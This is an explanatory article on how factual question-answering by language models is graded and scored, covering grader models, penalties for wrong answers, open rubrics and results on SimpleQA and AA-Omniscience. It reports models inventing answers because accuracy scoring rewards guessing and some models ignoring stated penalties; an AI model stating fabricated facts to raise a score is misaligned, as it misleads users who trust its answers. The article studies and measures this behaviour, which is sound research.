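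Putting 64 few-shot examples in the prompt raised InstructGPT's score by 21 points when answers were marked by exact match, but by only 4 when people judged them. Most of the apparent gain came from shorter answers that the program could match. This fits the explanation of GPT-3's large gains on WebQuestions, although nobody re-marked GPT-3's own answers in this study.

About half of the 493 right answers that exact match rejected had the same meaning as a listed answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Others were more or less specific than the listed answer ("1960" for "July 4, 1960") or answered a question whose list of right answers was incomplete.

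The size of the undercount depends on the dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems. On Natural Questions, one of them scored 50.7% by string matching and 70.3% by hand, which moved it from last place to third. On TriviaQA, scoring by hand raised no system by more than five points and left the order the same. The problem persists with newer models. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked 141 answers from two recent models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any reply that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

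### Grader models

A grader model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, together with instructions and worked examples, and returns a label. It only has to judge whether the reply agrees with the reference answer, which is much easier than answering the question. On the maths problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a grader with 1.7 billion parameters and the reference answer agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check, while a model about 400 times larger did much worse without the reference. At the price Feng and colleagues give, about $0.0008 per answer, grading all of SimpleQA would cost less than four dollars.

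A ChatGPT model grades each SimpleQA answer by choosing one of three labels. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (the answer is Wout Weghorst).

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
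| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Lacks the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The second example shows how the rules treat a reply that gives several answers in case one is right. Expressing doubt doesn't change the mark. A reply that names both of Barack Obama's daughters and adds "I'm not sure" is correct, and a reply that gives a wrong name is incorrect even if it expresses doubt.

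AA-Omniscience adds a fourth label for partly correct replies. For example, "25" is too imprecise to count as a fully correct answer to the coal coke question. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human marking more closely than the three other models they tried, including GPT-5.

Neither set of grading instructions is entirely consistent. By SimpleQA's definitions, "Malia" alone should be "not attempted" when the question asks for the names of both daughters, but the examples given to the grader mark it as incorrect. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28.

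AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA also treat hedging differently. One AA-Omniscience example is about which philosopher proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment (Carl Ginet). A reply that disclaims any knowledge and then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet is labelled "not attempted". SimpleQA's examples label a string of alternative guesses incorrect, so its grader might well mark the same reply wrong. Abstention rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

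### How well do graders agree with people?

Automated graders agree very closely with people on short answers that have a clear reference. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's decisions, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had also graded. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement on three types of question. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports somewhat lower grader accuracy, 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones.

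The grader and people agree less often when the judgment is less clear-cut. *ListQA* (2026) found 92.8% agreement on 3,313 items with list answers (kappa 0.793), and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% on legal questions. In nearly all the legal disagreements, the grader rejected a right answer, often because it was accurate but not specific enough. Accuracy would have been 62% by the grader's judgments, compared with 72% by people's.

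Abstentions are even harder to grade. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 84% agreement between a person and its grader, GPT-4o mini, on how replies handled abstention. This is the most worrying of these figures because the number of fabricated answers a test counts depends on which replies are marked wrong and which are marked as abstentions. However, GPT-4o mini is a weak grader, and a stronger one might do better.

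In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had SimpleQA's grader mark each reply ten times, with the randomness of its output turned up, and read the replies whose labels varied most. Some were evasions. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department (the answer is seven), a model replied that the show never gives an exact number. That reply could pass for an abstention, but it is also a false statement about the show. Other replies were right but added extra detail, or gave numbers that were nearly right, such as 180 stars an hour when the correct answer was 200. For numerical questions, Haas and colleagues now give the grader an explicit range, so that it accepts any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

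Early graders too often accepted long answers that were wrong. InstructGPT's zero-shot replies tended to be full statements with supporting detail, and Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong ones whose content they could not trace to any source. As graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these and GPT-4 only 9. Accepting them led InstructGPT to rank the zero-shot version above the few-shot version, while human graders ranked the few-shot version higher. The newer graders in *ListQA* and *Beyond Case Law* err mostly by rejecting right answers.

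Long replies still need a strong grader. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked many models for a biography of himself, listed their false claims, and had five graders look for those claims in the texts. GPT-4o mini found 34% of the false claims, and three quarters of its reports were false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, with almost no false alarms. This tests only whether a grader can recognise errors that a person has already found, which is easier than checking a long answer claim by claim.

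A grader can also agree closely with people because both make the same mistake. The people who checked Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each reply with the reference answer, just as the grader did, so if the reference was wrong or incomplete, both would reject a right answer. Feng and colleagues instead had people look up the facts for 400 answers from older systems. Compared with their judgments, a grader that saw only the references rejected about 20% of right answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. Giving a grader Wikipedia passages to use when a reply didn't match the reference cut the share of right answers rejected to an average of 8%, but raised the share of wrong answers accepted to an average of 7%. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grader, this method's overall error was no lower than that of graders that saw only the references.

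## How should a test score "I don't know"?

Grader models on tests such as SimpleQA label wrong answers and abstentions separately, but testers still have to decide how many points each should earn. Most benchmarks give zero for both, so a model loses no points by inventing an answer. The main alternative is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some exams for people do. Kalai and colleagues also want testers to tell the model beforehand how large the deduction is.

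### Why accuracy favours guessing

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a model that is asked for someone's birthday and has no information about it. If the model guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A test scored on accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the guess is worth 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth 0. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect to gain one point and state 364 false birthdays without losing any points.

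The same reasoning works for any question:

1. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right.
2. The guess earns 1 point with probability p and 0 points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p.
3. An abstention earns 0 points.
4. A probability can't be negative, so on average the guess never scores worse than the abstention, and it scores better whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a probability p above zero of being marked correct. They assume a finite list of possible replies, at least one of which the grader would mark correct. Even if the model doesn't know which one, the chances it gives to the replies must add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model finds its answers, so a model that can search the web still gains by guessing when the search fails, as they note in OpenAI's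 2025 preprint of the paper.

This result is about scores, and it takes a further argument to show that they cause models to behave as they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers consult benchmark results when choosing training data, methods and which versions to release, so habits that raise the score tend to survive. That is plausible, but developers can decide against the higher-scoring option. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

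### Deducting points for wrong answers

Exams for people can also reward bluffing, and some have discouraged it by penalizing wrong answers or, equivalently, giving partial credit for blanks. According to OpenAI, these include India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

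p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

points from answering. This is more than the zero it would get for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L. Dividing by 1 + L gives the rule: answer only if your chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The last two columns of the table apply the rule to a model that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
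|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The rule is much older than large language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns one loss to a mistake and another to a rejection, and that the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected loss from deciding is higher than the loss from rejecting. On a test with an error penalty, a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less. Answering therefore loses (1 − p)(1 + L) points on average, which is more than the 1 point lost by abstaining exactly when p is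 below L/(1 + L).

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, where t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is the same when an error loses 3 points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version. For a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its confidence is accurate. Under any of these versions, a model with 90% confidence in answers that are right half the time will score lower on average than if it had abstained.

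### The same replies under different measures

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues got for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show how much a model's score depends on the choice of measure. In the table, C, W and A are the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%.

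| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + W + A) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Correct given attempted | C / (C + W) | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2C / (2C + 2W + A) | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Net score (L = 1) | C − W | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Penalised score (L = 3) | C − 3W | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| Hallucination rate | W / (W + A) | 24.8% | 96.7% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini only on accuracy, by 4.6 points. It also gave 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so if a right answer earns one point, a penalty of about 0.08 points (4.6/56) for each wrong answer would make their scores equal. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5-mini.

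A model could score 100% on "correct given attempted" by answering one question it was sure of and declining the other 4,325. Wei and colleagues therefore combined this measure with accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They concede that the F-score still rewards guessing, because a model always gains by answering when it is at least 50% sure.

In most cases the F-score rewards guessing at much lower confidence than that. Answering a question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the answer is right. So a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, which for GPT-5-mini is about 12%. When Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 to 35.0. Its net score was much worse,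 −22.6 against −7.2, because it answered nearly everything and got 60.8% of the questions wrong.

To close this loophole, Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right, and none of the eight models they tested came close. Jackson and colleagues adopted the idea with a penalty of 1 in their Omniscience Index, which is the net score in the table and runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct replies score zero in the index, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, along with wrong answers and abstentions.

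The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It doesn't account for how often the model is right. Suppose one model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, while another answers 10 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 45. The first has a hallucination rate of 100% and the second a rate of 50%, although the second gives more than four times as many false answers.

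Real results can mislead in the same way. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, while Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49%, calculated from its published scores. But Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly and Haiku 16%, and Opus had the better net score, 4.8 against roughly −6. Jackson and colleagues publish the hallucination rate alongside accuracy and rank models by the net score, which avoids the worst misreadings. They also suggest that models like Haiku might work well with a search tool, because such models tend to recognise when they need one.

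### What influential benchmarks reward

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience at least record abstentions. To find out how common that is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in 2025: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The leaderboards drew on ten benchmarks in total, and the team's OpenAI preprint lists how each benchmark treats a reply of "I don't know".

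| What the model has to produce | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from listed options | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| The answer to a maths problem | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| A choice or a short answer, depending on the question | BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A text that follows set instructions | IFEval | None |
| A repair to a piece of software | SWE-bench | None |
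| A reply to a real user's message | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may score a partly invented answer above an honest "I don't know". Its grader model marks replies out of ten, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

The count of nine out of ten somewhat overstates the problem for factual questions. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where it is unclear what abstaining would mean. The larger HELM collection also includes tests that reward "I don't know". In a question from one of them, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam all contain factual questions that a model may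 be unable to answer, and all three score "I don't know" as a failure.

Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error can't replace a count of fabricated answers. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

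Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's preprint that adding more tests for hallucination won't solve the problem. They compare hallucination with a model's tendency to start too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can fix that tendency, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on anything else. But abstaining more often lowers accuracy on every benchmark that gives no credit for it, so a developer who improves a model's result on one hallucination test may lower its scores on many other benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

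### Telling the model the rules

One proposal is the open rubric, where the question comes with a statement of how the tester will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most tests have a closed rubric, where the model sees only the question. With an open rubric, a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students do when they know the marking scheme.

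Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces fabricated answers. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, four leading models of the time and a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both replies, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, its first reply stands. If not, the final answer is "I don't know".

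The check relies on the idea that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while two guesses will often differ. For the open rubric, the researchers added a line of instructions to each question. At a penalty of 3, for example, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and said that an abstention would count as 75% correct. At a penalty of 0, they told the model never to abstain, so for the check it chose the better of its two replies instead.

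In the table, the number before each arrow is the average score per question without the check, and the number after it is the score with the check.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
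| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The second row is somewhat uncertain because the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, as the first column of scores shows, and Gemini 3 Pro lost ten points. Gemini's share of wrong answers, which is its accuracy minus its score at L = 1, fell from 28% to 9%. In every hundred questions, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Most users would probably welcome that exchange, but a developer might reject the check because it would lower the model's rank on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

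With an open rubric, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. They were overconfident, since a score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right.

The experiment supports penalizing errors more clearly than it supports telling models about the penalty. At L = 1, the check helped every model even under the closed rubric, where the models knew nothing of the penalty. Stating the rubric changed whether the check helped only at L = 0, and there the researchers had replaced the check with a version that never abstains. The replacement is reasonable, because a model that knows errors carry no penalty has no reason to abstain, but it means the two L = 0 columns compare different methods. The models'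 scores without the check are better evidence for stating the rubric, because stating it raised them at L = 1, with Grok 4 rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

The open rubric also changes the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, reversing their order on accuracy. o4-mini had led earlier because it guessed more often. GPT-5-mini gained only 5.8 points of accuracy by answering nearly all the questions it had previously declined, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of its extra answers was right, so declining those questions had mostly prevented errors.

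### Do models follow a stated penalty?

An open rubric is only useful if models act on it. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Other researchers have found that models respond much less.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question, even on the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues then discarded answers for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models listed for that benchmark at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's average, on a scale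 adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Even then, none of the ten did better than a program that always abstains.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most direct reply to Kalai and colleagues. Moon tested their wording on twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more.

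Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. A model would not do this if it followed the rule and its estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same. It happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model. The wording of the rule mattered more than the number in it. Three wordings of the same 75% threshold produced abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%.

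Moon tested whether these models failed only because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The models' choices hardly changed between these thresholds, so being unable to estimate their chances can't be the whole explanation.

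The largest model Moon tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the strongest models ignore stated penalties, and the leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did respond to them. But a model can respond in the right direction and still follow the rule poorly. In work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), which Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, yet declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the penalty for errors. Moon recommends that testers also report whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers.

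### Objections to penalising errors

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero, however heavily wrong answers were penalised. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models first tested on AA-Omniscience, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that real models don't behave like this, since the most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. A stronger defence is that zero is a fair score for a program that neither informs nor misleads anyone. If errors do as much harm as the penalty assumes, a model with a negative score does more harm than good on those questions. But the test questions are deliberately hard, so a model with a net score of −20 could still score well above zero on the questions people usually ask.

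Any particular penalty is also hard to justify. Some errors do far more harm than others, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the 50% threshold implied by the net score won't suit every use. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking.

OpenAI's preprint argues that an arbitrary penalty for wrong answers does little harm as long as the question states it, because a good model can adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, models that guess when unsure will tend to score best when it is low, and models that abstain when it is high. No model will score best at every penalty unless it is always right. An easier remedy for existing tests is to publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their own use.

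A penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to say "I don't know" more than it encourages hedged guesses. SimpleQA's grader ignores expressions of doubt, so a hedged wrong guess loses as many points as an unhedged one. But people often find a hedged guess useful, for instance when they can easily check it. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, but argues that it is better than a scheme with no place for "I don't know".

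The most serious objection to open rubrics is that people don't include scoring rules in their questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer will lose nine points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when it saw only the question and 1.5% when told never to abstain, and the first figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. The open rubric instead tests whether a developer or user can adjust the model's caution by asking.

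The instructions for AA-Omniscience are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't mention points. Kalai and colleagues also suggest closed-rubric tests, in which each question has its own penalty, hidden from the model. Such a test could measure whether a model recognises without being told that a mistake about a lift's load limit is worse than one about an acronym, but its builders would first have to assign a number to each kind of harm.

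## How accurate are models on short questions, and how often do they invent answers?

The best models of late 2026 correctly answer about two thirds of very hard factual questions from memory. They differ far more in how often they give a false answer when they don't give a fully correct one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 does so about seven times in ten, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about once in ten. Most of the evidence comes from three closed-book tests, SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, whose builders all looked for questions that the models of the day got wrong.

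### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to separate the leading models. Its writers screened each question with four model replies and kept it only if at least one reply was false, so they dropped any question that the models declined to answer all four times. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues took one of the four from the weaker GPT-3.5 instead, which made the questions slightly easier and the test more informative about small models. This screening favoured questions that GPT-4 answers falsely, which may make OpenAI's models of that period look somewhat more prone to fabrication than they were.

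Each question needed a second person's agreement on the answer and sources from at least two websites. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions that met these requirements, and the grader model marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grader had made 15 mistakes and the third person 13, which left 28 faulty questions, or about 3% of the 1,000. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian fair, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

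The table shows seven of the eight models in the original results. The last column is the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct), calculated from the other columns. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 51 |
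| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 99 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 21 |

No model answered half the questions correctly, and GPT-4o mini got nine in ten wrong. The Claude models also did badly, although nobody had used them to screen the questions. Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models in general.

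The best score has since risen by about thirty points. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, lists 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, both from February 2026. Kalai and colleagues measured a similar 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the best score is probably higher now.

### SimpleQA Verified

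SimpleQA is repetitive. For example, it contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of its answers are dates. Haas and colleagues at Google cut it to 1,000 questions and tracked how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score changed as they did so.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page and remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
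| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with ambiguities or conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Fixing the questions and reference answers raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4, so faults in the test or strict marking of numbers had lowered it by about four points. The last step removed questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, which cancelled most of this gain.

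On average, the thirteen models tested scored almost the same on the new set as on the old one, but some scores changed by several points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The way the questions were selected may explain part of this. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that all three of their screening models had missed. Those three included GPT-4o and the direct predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4. A gap of three or four points between models from different companies therefore means little on this test.

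When the test came out in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 55.3%, followed by o3 with 51.6% and GPT-5 with 50.9%. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book FACTS test, which implies an accuracy of about 76%. Cheng and colleagues built that test from questions that reflect what many users want to know and whose answers all appear in Wikipedia.

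Models that can use tools such as search answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to Haas and colleagues. They can evidently interpret the questions, but without search they lack the facts needed to answer them.

The research institute Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified on many models, and in August 2026 it changed the prompt because abstention rates varied too widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given only the question. The new prompt tells models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models Epoch AI retested, it cut the average abstention rate from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy a fairer comparison of what models have learned, but the new scores don't measure how often a model would fabricate an answer if it weren't asked to guess.

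### AA-Omniscience at its launch

*AA-Omniscience* does the opposite, telling models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It gives them no tools. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, such as law, health and software engineering. Together, the six fields account for 44% of US wages.

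A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation. It also filtered out easy questions and made vague ones more specific. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Generating questions automatically makes the test easy to extend and update, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might favor GPT-5 and related models. GPT-5 tied for the best accuracy, so the results don't rule this out. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

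Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a positive net score, meaning more correct answers than wrong ones. The table compares four of the 36 with two models from about 1 November 2026, when the test was in its second version. Artificial Analysis published at least two figures for each model, and the rest are calculated from those. All columns except the net score are rounded percentages.

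| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |

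Claude 4.1 Opus came first in 2025 despite being less accurate than Grok 4 and GPT-5, because it gave fewer false answers. By field, Claude led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science.

### AA-Omniscience a year later

Accuracy on the original questions rose quickly. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5's 57% as the best result before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. A later version of the ranking lists Fable 5 at 65% and Fable 5.1 at 67%. These results come from the same test as the 39% from November 2025, so they are good evidence that models now recall many more facts.

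In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed the questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, rewrote ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, though the median change was 0.6, so results from the two versions are broadly comparable.

About 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 68%, and gave it a net score of 46. These two numbers are enough to work out how often it fabricates:

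1. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers 68 correctly.
2. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so it answers 68 − 46 = 22 wrongly.
3. It fails to give a fully correct answer to 100 − 68 = 32.
4. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

Rounding in the published figures means that the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, with a published score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, then c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about seventeen more false ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only for someone who thinks that a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

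Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave at most four false answers per hundred questions. But its net score was below the top three, the lowest of which was 46. With so few false answers, a net score below 46 means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The Claude figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from combinations of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The entries for Fable 5.1 include a similar fallback.

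Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, places two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second on accuracy. Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, meaning that OpenAI's best model still gave a false answer in most of the cases where it didn't give a correct one, even though it was instructed to admit when it didn't know. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%.

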